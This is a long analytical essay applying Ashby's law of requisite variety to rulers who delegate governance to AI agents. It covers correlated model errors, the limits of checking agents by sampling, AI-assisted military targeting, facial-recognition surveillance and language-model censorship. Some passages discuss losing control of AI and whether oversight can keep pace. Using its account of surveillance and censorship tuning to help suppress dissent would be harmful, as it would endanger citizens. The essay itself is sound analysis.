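Suppose a ruler instructs his agents to keep everyone fed and the streets calm. If 1,200 shops order bread one evening and the bakeries can fill only 800 orders, the agents have to choose between the hungriest districts and the ones most likely to riot. The ruler could rank the two goals with very little information, since ordering even ten goals takes only 22 bits. But if calm strictly came first, the agents would let a quiet town go hungry to prevent one broken window elsewhere. To avoid this, the ruler would have to say how much hunger to accept to prevent a given amount of disorder, in circumstances he has not imagined.

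The agents could ask the ruler. If one case in 10,000 raised a question, he would get 5,000 questions a day and have under nine seconds for each. If one in a million did, he would get fifty and could answer them properly, but the agents would then be deciding which questions were important enough to ask.

They could also predict his answers from everything he had said and done before. This would work best for cases like those he had already decided, and it would extend his preferences to matters he could never have attended to. Officials have long done something similar. The historian Ian Kershaw took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from a 1934 speech in which a Nazi official urged others to do what Hitler would want without waiting for orders. People who guess at a leader's wishes can go further than the leader would have gone. And on many questions, as Shalizi pointed out about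 dictators, the ruler has no preference to predict.

Predictions based on a ruler's past decisions would also be slow to reflect a change of mind. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals, change them and achieve them reliably. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport, for example, may lose the holiday by refusing to take another road or a later flight. A ruler whose agents kept pursuing goals the ruler had since dropped would have lost control in this sense, however well the agents pursued them.

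### What agents can do and what they will do

An anxious ruler might replace vague goals with strict rules, but these would limit the range of situations the agents can handle. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's **intrinsic variety**, which is what it can do, from its **effective variety**, which is what it will actually do. They argue that Ashby's law applies to effective variety. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if somebody has set it never to run at full power, its effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety.

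Suppose each of the bread ministry's 5,000 shops has an agent that can arrange the shop's delivery in 64 ways, which gives it 6 bits of variety. Together the agents have 30,000 bits of intrinsic variety, more than enough for the 7,925 bits of disturbance that the shops produce each night. If the ministry lets each agent choose only between a standard load and no load, each has 1 bit, and their effective variety is 5,000 bits. By Ashby's inequality, at least 2,925 bits of disturbance reach the customers unless something else absorbs them.

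Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, meaning how far the delegates' goals serve the ruler's. Rules that hold delegates to the ruler's goals usually also limit what the delegates can cope with. The trade-off is not exact, since a rule against responses that nobody needs doesn't make delegates less able to cope. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* also points out that an agent may have more variety with a few tools it can combine freely than with a larger set it uses rigidly. For example, an agent that can use ten tools in any sequence of three has 1,000 possible actions, while one that uses a hundred tools one at a time has only 100.

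### A million copies of one official

A million agents running on the same model may still respond in a million different ways, because each is reading about a different case. For example, 5,000 copies can each send a different shop what it needs. But copies share any gaps in the model's knowledge, so a new kind of fraud that fools one will probably fool them all. Among a thousand officials with different backgrounds, a few might notice it and warn the others.

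Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Among human forecasters, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

A standard formula turns these correlations into a number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, then their average forecast is as good as that of

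n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With the three models' average correlation of 0.77, they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million such models would be worth only 1.3. With a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and a million people are worth five.

The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other research, and surprising events can make anyone's errors look alike. GPT-4o is also an old model now, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are more accurate models. Models with the same developer or architecture also share more errors.

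Shared errors limit what extra agents can add to a team. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) counts a team's independent lines of reasoning instead of its members. If each new line has a probability α of uncovering evidence that the others missed, then K lines leave at most a fraction (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty. With an α of 0.5, one line leaves at most half of the uncertainty, two leave a quarter and four leave a sixteenth. Sixteen copies that reason alike count as one line. In experiments with small models on seven sets of test questions, two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

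A ruler could make copies differ by giving them different roles. When Yang and colleagues had eight agents debate school mathematics problems, assigning them different personas raised the share of correct answers from 75.4% to 85.7%. When the agents voted without debating, the gain was only about three points.

Personas may help less with political questions that have no correct answer. Fadel and colleagues gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss four contested topics for ten rounds. They also ran the same agents alone, with each seeing only its own earlier replies. Alone, the agents lost 44% of the variation in their opinions on average. In 98 of 108 comparisons, they lost more when they talked to each other, and in 53 group runs every agent with an opinion ended up on the same side. Three versions of the instructions meant to preserve disagreement mostly delayed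 the collapse by about one round. The models were small, and larger ones may hold their positions better, but a ruler who consulted 25 such advisers could mistake their agreement for 25 separate opinions.

Human officials share errors too, especially when they fear the same ruler. The low correlations among human forecasters come from people who were free to disagree, so the errors of a dictatorship's officials might be more correlated. Once somebody finds a mistake, though, one correction can fix every AI copy overnight, whereas retraining a million officials takes years.

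### Checking the results

In Ashby's game, the controller C gets complete control only if the regulator R is perfect, and a real ruler has to find out whether the agents are. Suppose the agents decide 50 million cases a day and get one in 10,000 badly wrong, or 5,000 a day. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of these bad decisions, the ruler would have to read about 30,000 random cases. At one a minute for twelve hours a day, this would take six weeks, and the agents would meanwhile make about 200,000 more bad decisions.

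Forty-two inspectors could read the same 30,000 cases in a day. Sampling therefore works well for errors that an inspector can recognise, such as a payment to somebody who has died. It is far less useful when the right answer is unclear. If agents recommend arresting a man because he might start a riot, and no riot happens, nobody can easily tell whether the agents were right.

Researchers have similar worries about AI that does AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether human oversight can keep up as this work accelerates. They say the existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may not answer that question, and propose measures that track oversight directly.

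### Delegation on a large scale so far

One of the largest publicly known teams of AI agents worked in biology. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA data "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search the data, and that the system's function remains unknown. The search took 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 agent-hours, which is about ten years of full-time work for one person.

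Biologists dispute how much of the selection came from the agents. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

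Even if Anthropic's account is right, the task was unusually easy to delegate. The agents could search different stretches of DNA without affecting each other's work, false leads did little harm, and scientists could test the promising ones in a laboratory. A government's decisions, however, affect one another, and it often cannot undo a mistake.

Software is a harder test because the parts of a program have to work together. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that by September AI was producing 91.3% of code changes inside Google DeepMind. Only 11.9% of the changes counted as fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work or rewrote parts of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration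 of its AI research and development.

If agents needed as much help with a million government decisions a day, and one person could steer twenty a day, the ruler would need about 44,000 people to steer them. Each would know more than the ruler about the decisions they steered. But the figures measure how often people stepped in, not how often the work would have failed without them, and the share of work in which people step in could fall quickly. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. That could be true even if people still steer most of the changes.

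The most serious evidence comes from war. In the first months of 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One commander approving every strike would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Several teams approving strikes at once would have had longer, but the commander would then have depended on their judgement.

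One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the intelligence was out of date, being able to strike more targets would not have corrected it. The failure would then fit Ashby's account, in which responses help only as far as they carry information about present conditions.

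It is also unclear how much of the work people had delegated to AI. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school.

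## Making society simpler through surveillance and repression

A ruler whose agents have too few responses can try to reduce the number of things they have to respond to, which by Ashby's law has the same effect as giving them more responses. Preventing an activity often takes less work than supervising it. For example, one decree can close every private bakery in the country, while inspecting them all would take thousands of officials.

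### A forest that officials could count

The best-known work on this strategy is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott. He uses **legibility** to mean how far a state has simplified a society so that officials can read and administer it. Early modern rulers knew very little about who their subjects were, what land they held or what it yielded. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers changed that, and made it easier to tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion. Scott's opening example is how German states simplified their forests in the same way.

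In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared that wood was running short, and they wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then counted the nails they had used to find how many trees there were of each size. Mathematicians worked out how much wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters could use the resulting tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest from a small part of it.

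At this stage only the records were simple. Foresters then changed the forests to match the records by clearing the underbrush, reducing the number of species and planting trees of the same age in straight rows. Suppose an old forest has eight species in five sizes. Each tree is one of forty kinds, and identifying which kind takes 5.3 bits, so 10,000 trees have about 53,000 bits of variety. A plantation of 10,000 Norway spruces of the same age has none, and an unskilled crew can look after it with a few standard rules.

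Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had taken from the old forests. But the first crop of spruce did so well as a source of timber over its eighty years or so that foresters around the world copied the method. Later crops yielded 20 to 30% less. Scott explains that the first spruces had lived off soil that the old forest had built up. Trees of the same age also fell together in storms, and pests that specialised in spruce multiplied. Foresters put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees where birds had lived, and brought in ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after.

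In Ashby's terms, the foresters removed a buffer along with the variety. An insect that kills oaks leaves lindens alone, so a mixed forest absorbs many attacks without help. In a spruce plantation, the foresters had to deal with every pest themselves, using insecticide and fertiliser. Simplifying a system can therefore leave its regulator with more to do, and the extra work may not appear for decades.

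Scott accepts that a state needs legibility to pay pensions and fight epidemics, though it also needs it to round people up. He argues that legibility leads to disaster only when combined with three other conditions: faith that experts can redesign society scientifically, a government willing to force the design on people, and a population too weak to resist. AI could greatly improve a state's legibility, and surveillance could also help make the population too weak to resist. A reader's comment published by the Cosmos Institute suggests that Scott is therefore a better guide to AI planning than Hayek. The reader argues that even if perfect planning is impossible, a state with much better tools could plan far more than states do now and cause significant damage.

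### Forms, censorship and fear

A standard form limits what officials can record. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's health-code apps gave each user a green, yellow or red status, which summed up in 1.58 bits where a person had been and whom they might have met. A simplification like this changes people's lives once somebody enforces it. When guards turned away anyone with a red code, people had to plan their days around the colours. Scott makes a similar point about land registers, which create a system of ownership as well as describing one, because the law enforces their categories.

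Censorship mostly limits what people can do together. Officials can deal one at a time with a thousand people who each complain about something different, but a thousand people in one square with the same demand may be more than the local police can handle, even though they have far less variety. A censor who deletes calls to gather but leaves ordinary complaints alone therefore removes the disturbance that most threatens a ruler and keeps a source of information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, cite a 2013 study which speculated that Chinese censors had been slow to delete complaints for this reason, but expect the practice to fade as Beijing puts more weight on social harmony and on protecting senior officials.

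Fear makes people limit themselves. Suppose a citizen who dislikes a new policy could react in eight ways, such as petitioning, striking, marching or posting a complaint. Eight options amount to 3 bits of variety per citizen, or 3 million bits for a million citizens. If fear leaves each of them only two choices, supporting the policy or grumbling at home, the total falls to a million bits, and the police need not respond to grumbling that nobody hears. But supporters and grumblers look the same from outside, so the government no longer learns anything from how people react.

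A government may be able to create fear without much real surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, compare AI with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a round prison in which any inmate might be watched at any moment. People who believe the state's software sees everything will censor themselves even where nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff, because people lose their fear when they see the system make obvious mistakes.

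### Facial recognition and protest

The most careful evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events in the world's news, with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. Local governments bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places and periods typically differ) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. After buying the technology, police forces hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones had desk jobs.

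Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the technology worked. Simply comparing places with more and less of it would have been misleading, because places with the most unrest also bought the most. Weather such as rain and thunder can affect whether a discontented town protests on a given day, but it has nothing to do with police budgets. From eighteen weather measures, they identified the conditions that tended to come with unrest, then tested whether those conditions had less effect on unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

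Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. In a place with average purchases of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of police AI reduced that effect by about 0.23, or a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras, measured together, reduced it by about 0.57, or more than half, while cameras without AI made no clear difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies did not reduce the effect either, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run local governments buying more technology.

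The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only two of the four versions that Beraja and colleagues report. They count unrest that reached the news, and a local government that is good at watching people may also be good at keeping protests out of the news. They answer this partly by showing that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably do not treat alike. Their method also measures only unrest that a change in the weather can prevent or trigger, so it would miss protests that go ahead in any weather, as those over a local bank's collapse might.

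After protests began in Iran in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people demonstrated across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. Identifying protesters helps the police only if they can then act against them, and when millions march, the software can identify far more people than the police have the officers and cells to arrest and hold.

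### Language models as censors

Older censorship software looks for banned words, which people avoid with puns and homophones, so companies also employ people to read posts. A language model can judge what a post means. TechCrunch reported in 2025 on a leaked dataset for training a model to do this. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. He expected such a model to be much more efficient than keyword filters and manual review, and to make finer distinctions. The dataset is good evidence of its makers' aims but doesn't show how well the model works.

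Another paper called *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) analyses an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese company developed and sells. The state also supervises companies' algorithms. Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms whose recommendation systems could sway public opinion have had to file details of those systems with the Cyberspace Administration and update the filing whenever the systems change.

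Every such system gives a post or a person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the state acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, some of whom will become opponents. They describe a cycle in which officials tighten restrictions around sensitive dates, provoke anger and then abruptly loosen the controls.

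### Zero-Covid

China's Covid-19 policy is the clearest recent case of a state suppressing one variable by force. From early 2020 the government tried to keep infections close to zero with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, and for a long time it succeeded. Most daily life continued between outbreaks, so officials had to suppress fairly little variety.

The virus then became much more contagious. If, without controls, each infected person would infect three others, the state can allow at most a third of the normal level of risky contact without the outbreak growing. If each person infected with a new variant would infect nine others, it can allow only a ninth. The state has to impose these limits on everybody in an affected city, because it does not know who is infected. By the summer of 2022, Farrell and colleagues were calling the policy's successes pyrrhic, since lockdowns against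 the Omicron variant had left people hungry and the economy in a terrible state.

Some people received a red health code by mistake and had no practical way to appeal. In Henan province, a corruption scandal started a run on several rural banks. When customers tried to travel to protest, local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them at home. People learned from this that a code's colour might have nothing to do with their health.

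In October 2022, a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the "dictator". In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Police later detained or pressured some of the protesters.

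The protests came at a time of heavy economic and administrative strain, and a variant this contagious might have ended the policy without them. Either way, controlling one variable shifted the country's variety into lost wages, food shortages and public anger rather than making the country simpler. These problems had little effect on the infection count but a large effect on public order.

### How control spoils its own information

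The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise, because they praise him whatever they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the **dictator's dilemma**. A dictator cannot tell how much support he has, even among his own ministers, so he may pay his followers more than he needs to keep them loyal. Some governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition offices, to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

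The economist Timur Kuran calls it **preference falsification** when people publicly express views they do not hold. His theory explains why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who take part in them. Suppose a town has ten discontented people. One will protest whatever happens, and the others will join only once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people, respectively, are already protesting. The first person protests alone and goes home. But if a quarrel with a policeman lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1, that person joins, which is enough for the next, and soon all ten are protesting. Nobody watching the town the day before could have seen any important difference.

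Repression also degrades the data that censorship software learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem. If one post in a hundred criticises the government, a million posts contain 10,000 examples for a model to learn from. If years of deletions and arrests cut that share to one in 10,000, a million posts contain only 100 examples, most of them mild or cryptic. Collecting a hundred million posts would restore the 10,000 examples, but they would not show how people write when they stop being careful.

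Yang tested the idea on ten million posts from the Chinese site Weibo, using a real model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive they were (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). According to his summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), censorship software became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger during crises, when people said what they really thought. Adding more censored data brought hardly any improvement, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese state could not delete them, improved accuracy significantly.

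Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, adds that better algorithms or more computing power cannot solve the problem. This was a reasonable conclusion from his experiment, but today's large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text from countries without such censorship, so censors' tools now partly incorporate the outside data that helped in his experiment. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also considers foreign posts as a remedy and finds that they have limits, while users inside China keep inventing new puns and cultural references. A model that can recognize dissent in general may therefore still miss a recent joke about a particular official.

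Even perfect censorship would reveal only which posts are hostile. A ruler also needs to know how many people are hostile and what they are angry about, and successful censorship makes that harder to find out.

Farrell and colleagues argue that AI could also make a ruler's assumptions look like facts. Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but last year the police patrolled one more heavily and made 60 arrests there against 40 in the other. If software assigns patrols in proportion to arrests, the police will probably make 60 and 40 again, which will seem to confirm that the first district is more dangerous. If it instead sends the first district even more patrols, the gap will grow. In a democracy, residents can protest or go to court, but where they cannot, the officials and the software may carry on with the same mistake.

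In their examples, people rather than AI distort the information that reaches the country's leaders. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, local officials ignored the system, punished the doctor Li Wenliang for his warning, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until their political meetings had finished. President Xi Jinping claimed that AI and big data had helped his campaign against rural poverty succeed, but later acknowledged that officials had moved some people from village homes into city flats to improve the figures. Farrell himself describes the essay's bold arguments as "plausibility claims", which is fair, because the essay shows that governments like China's get bad information but not that AI has yet made it worse.

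### Watching what people do

Defenders of AI-powered control can reply that a state no longer has to rely on what people say in public. A shopkeeper may praise the government on Weibo while moving his savings abroad. Cameras record where he goes, payment records show what he buys, and his private messages may contain what he really thinks. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores in a single system.

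AI could also question people one by one. Interviewing ten million citizens for twenty minutes each would take about 3.3 million hours, a year of full-time work for about 1,850 people. Software could do it in a week, ask follow-up questions, and compare each answer with what the person bought and wrote.

Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that such methods can find unknown opponents, because opponents are rare. Suppose a million people include 100 secret organisers, and software correctly classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else. It will flag 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so only about one in a hundred flagged people is an organiser. They argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach".

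That goes too far, because the state can check the flagged people again. If each further check is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, the innocent are soon cleared.

| Checks so far | Organisers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 |
| 3 | 97 | 1 |

Reading the messages of 10,000 suspects once took a large police force months, so states rarely did it. An AI could do it overnight, which greatly weakens the argument about rare events. But the table's figures hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If every check relies on the same clue, such as attending a particular mosque, the same innocent people will fail all of them. The police must also know how accurate each check is, which requires confirmed cases. If they arrest a man because the software named him as a future organiser, they may never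 find out whether he would have become one.

People also change their behaviour when they know the state is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Citizens leave their phones at home, pay in cash or talk in the park. These habits are less convenient and make it harder to organise anything large, which benefits the state even when it collects no useful information.

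### What people would do if others did

The part of the objection about public opinion is therefore weaker than it was. A state that reads private messages can learn a lot about discontent that people would never admit to an official, although the most careful will still avoid detection.

AI surveillance has more trouble with Kuran's thresholds. A woman's purchases don't show whether she would join a crowd of 500, and she may not know herself until she sees the crowd. An AI could estimate her threshold from how similar people behaved in earlier protests, but a state that suppresses protest well has few recent ones to learn from. People in the Soviet economy padded their reports because accurate information could hurt them, and AI does not remove that motive. Somebody still has to choose what the software looks for and tell the ruler when his favourite policy has failed. If he punishes people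 who bring bad news, they may adjust the software so that it doesn't report any.

Surveillance can make honest answers harder to get. Statisticians have a method called randomised response for asking about dangerous subjects. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise tells the truth, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 65% of people say "yes" to "Do you want the government to fall?", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who told the truth, which means about 30% of them want the government gone. A dictator could learn the mood of the country this way without identifying any opponents, but only if people believed that nobody could see the coin, and they are less likely to believe that as he installs more cameras.

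Researchers could test much of this by repeating Yang's experiment with current language models, trained only on material from before November 2022, and asking them to pick out posts about the blank-paper protests. They could also ask people the same questions through both AI interviews and randomised response, in places with more and fewer surveillance cameras. If surveillance only frightens people into hiding their views, the gap between the two sets of answers should be wider where there are more cameras.

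The most useful data would extend the study by Beraja and colleagues past 2020. The zero-Covid policy angered people in many cities at about the same time, while local police forces had bought very different amounts of facial recognition technology. If cities with more of it had fewer protests in November 2022 under equally severe lockdowns, the technology holds back serious unrest as well as protests that depend on the weather. If they had just as many, it probably succeeded earlier by keeping small protests off the street while the grievances remained. Researchers would need a count of protests that did not depend on local news, since the cities with the most cameras may also have the strictest censors.

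## What happens when the governed also have AI

Cameras and censorship software give a ruler an advantage partly because the public has nothing comparable. That may not last, since shopkeepers and protesters can use language models too. Under Ashby's law, control depends on the gap between the variety of disturbances, V(D), and the variety of the ruler's responses, V(R), and AI can raise both.

Suppose a tax office faces 20 bits of disturbance and has 18 bits of response. The 2-bit gap means it cannot limit the results to fewer than four different outcomes. Then taxpayers start using AI to find exemptions, arrange their affairs in new ways and contest decisions, which adds 10 bits of disturbance. The office's own AI adds 8 bits of response. The office can now respond in 256 times as many ways, but it faces 1,024 times as many disturbances. The gap grows to 4 bits and the minimum number of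 outcomes to sixteen, so the office has less control over the results even though it is far more capable.

If the taxpayers' AI had added only 6 bits, the office could have closed the gap completely. Ashby's law doesn't determine which side gains more from AI, and much of what people do with AI doesn't add to the variety the office has to handle. Using it to write sonnets, for example, doesn't make taxes harder to collect.

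Private AI can reduce the centre's work. If a baker's software finds another miller when the usual one fails, the bread ministry does not have to deal with the shortage. The software acts as a buffer, as a three-day stock of flour would. But it interferes if the ministry wants to decide who gets the flour.

### Know-how that leaves headquarters

The economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralise power in organisations but argues that it could also decentralise power. His *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* is a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of headquarters and local managers.

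Brynjolfsson and Hitzig focus on know-how that moves from managers to headquarters. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise, much of the know-how, such as marketing and supply chains, starts at headquarters, while many local decisions follow the franchise manual. If AI can copy a café manager's feel for her neighbourhood, it can also copy the franchiser's skills. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers as well as a large company, and might not need the franchiser.

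In the model, a local manager's use of AI raises their autonomy, α. Central ownership is sure to produce more only when the coordination gain, λ, exceeds 1 + 3α. For a café that mostly reheats the franchiser's pastries, with an α of 0.1, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 30%. If AI lifts α to 0.6, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 180%.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig anticipate this point but think central ownership will still be more attractive when λ is high and α is low. This does not fully answer Goldfarb, because he expects AI to raise α.

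Goldfarb also doubts that coordination requires central ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, give millions of small sellers tools for logistics, payments and analysis, while the sellers make their own business decisions. But a platform can raise its fees or remove a seller, so some sellers may be less independent than they look.

His second argument is that one person with AI may be able to do work that used to take a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. But a small firm competing with a headquarters would face teams that also have AI.

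Goldfarb's third argument is that AI may spread quickly. By 2000, more than 90% of large American establishments used the internet for basic services. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and by late 2024 about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why more powerful AI would spread less widely, though he thinks how widely it spreads depends on continued competition between developers and on rules that allow open models.

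He also has "quibbles" with the step from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If that step is valid, he says, the possibility of decentralisation equally suggests a new era of entrepreneurial democratic capitalism. Both conclusions go well beyond the model, which is about who owns the ovens.

### Machines that multiply the contingencies

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that even if AI made every decision, nobody could list everything that might happen, especially when "the machines themselves multiply the number of contingencies". Their point closely fits Ashby's law. They call this situation a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. AI agents across an economy may therefore need the authority to act on their own when something unforeseen happens.

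Suppose a benefits office refuses 100,000 claims a year. Writing an appeal takes a day, so only one applicant in fifty bothers, and the office gets 2,000. If AI can write an appeal in five minutes and half the applicants send one, the office gets 50,000. The office can handle that volume with its own AI, but applicants can also share their results, and their software can work out which arguments succeed. Once thousands of people use a successful argument, the office changes its rules, and the software starts looking for gaps in the new ones. In Ashby's game, the table stays the same while D and R play, but here each response by the office can add new rows to the table.

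Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still think centralisation could win if communication keeps improving. They cite 2025 research in which groups of AI agents often did no better than one strong agent with good tools. Those agents shared a task, but the applicants are not trying to help the office, so the office would gain little if they failed to work as a team.

A better reason to think the office could cope is that applicants may all use the same few models. Models from three companies made very similar errors on forecasting questions, and appeals written by similar models may also resemble one another. If the 50,000 letters contain only thirty different arguments, the office needs thirty good replies, and it might find those letters easier to handle than 2,000 that people wrote themselves.

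### The falling price of a given ability

People can add to the variety a ruler faces only if they can afford capable AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

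At that rate, a task that costs a government a million dollars today would cost a citizen a thousand dollars in about two years and eight months. The wait might be shorter for a new ability, because prices fall fastest at first, by about 75-fold a year, before slowing to less than fivefold a year after two years.

These figures probably overstate how quickly finished work gets cheaper. One reader of the article objected that the costs of failed attempts, checking and having a person approve the result are likely to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be covering part of the cost. Both objections apply to ministries and citizens, although a ministry can more easily afford the checking.

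Falling prices also help whoever has the best models. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading companies' models are quickly becoming cheaper as well as smarter. A ruler with access to them could spend the savings on more agents.

### How far behind the public is

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anybody with suitable hardware can run it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October. The British government's AI safety institute had estimated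 four to seven months for those skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have trained their models on the public questions.

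Suppose the latest AI adds 6 bits a year to the responses of whoever has it. If the governed are four months behind, the ruler leads by 2 bits, and if they are ten months behind, by 5. The ruler keeps this lead as long as the lag lasts, even though everyone's AI keeps improving. If progress speeds up, the same lag will give the ruler a larger lead. The published estimates cannot include models that a company or government keeps to itself, so a ruler with access to those could be further ahead.

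Whether a government's lead in AI matters depends on what each side is trying to do. A baker predicting Saturday's demand needs only a good enough model, even if the ministry has a better one. The lead matters much more in a direct contest. A dissident whose model is excellent by last year's standards may still fail to disguise a message from a censor with this year's model.

### Bigger machines

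The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, compares today's AI with the computers of the 1960s, which were large, expensive and disliked by people who associated them with the military. Some Californian hackers believed small, cheap machines could free people instead, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak says AI is developing in the opposite direction, because developers make models more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity.

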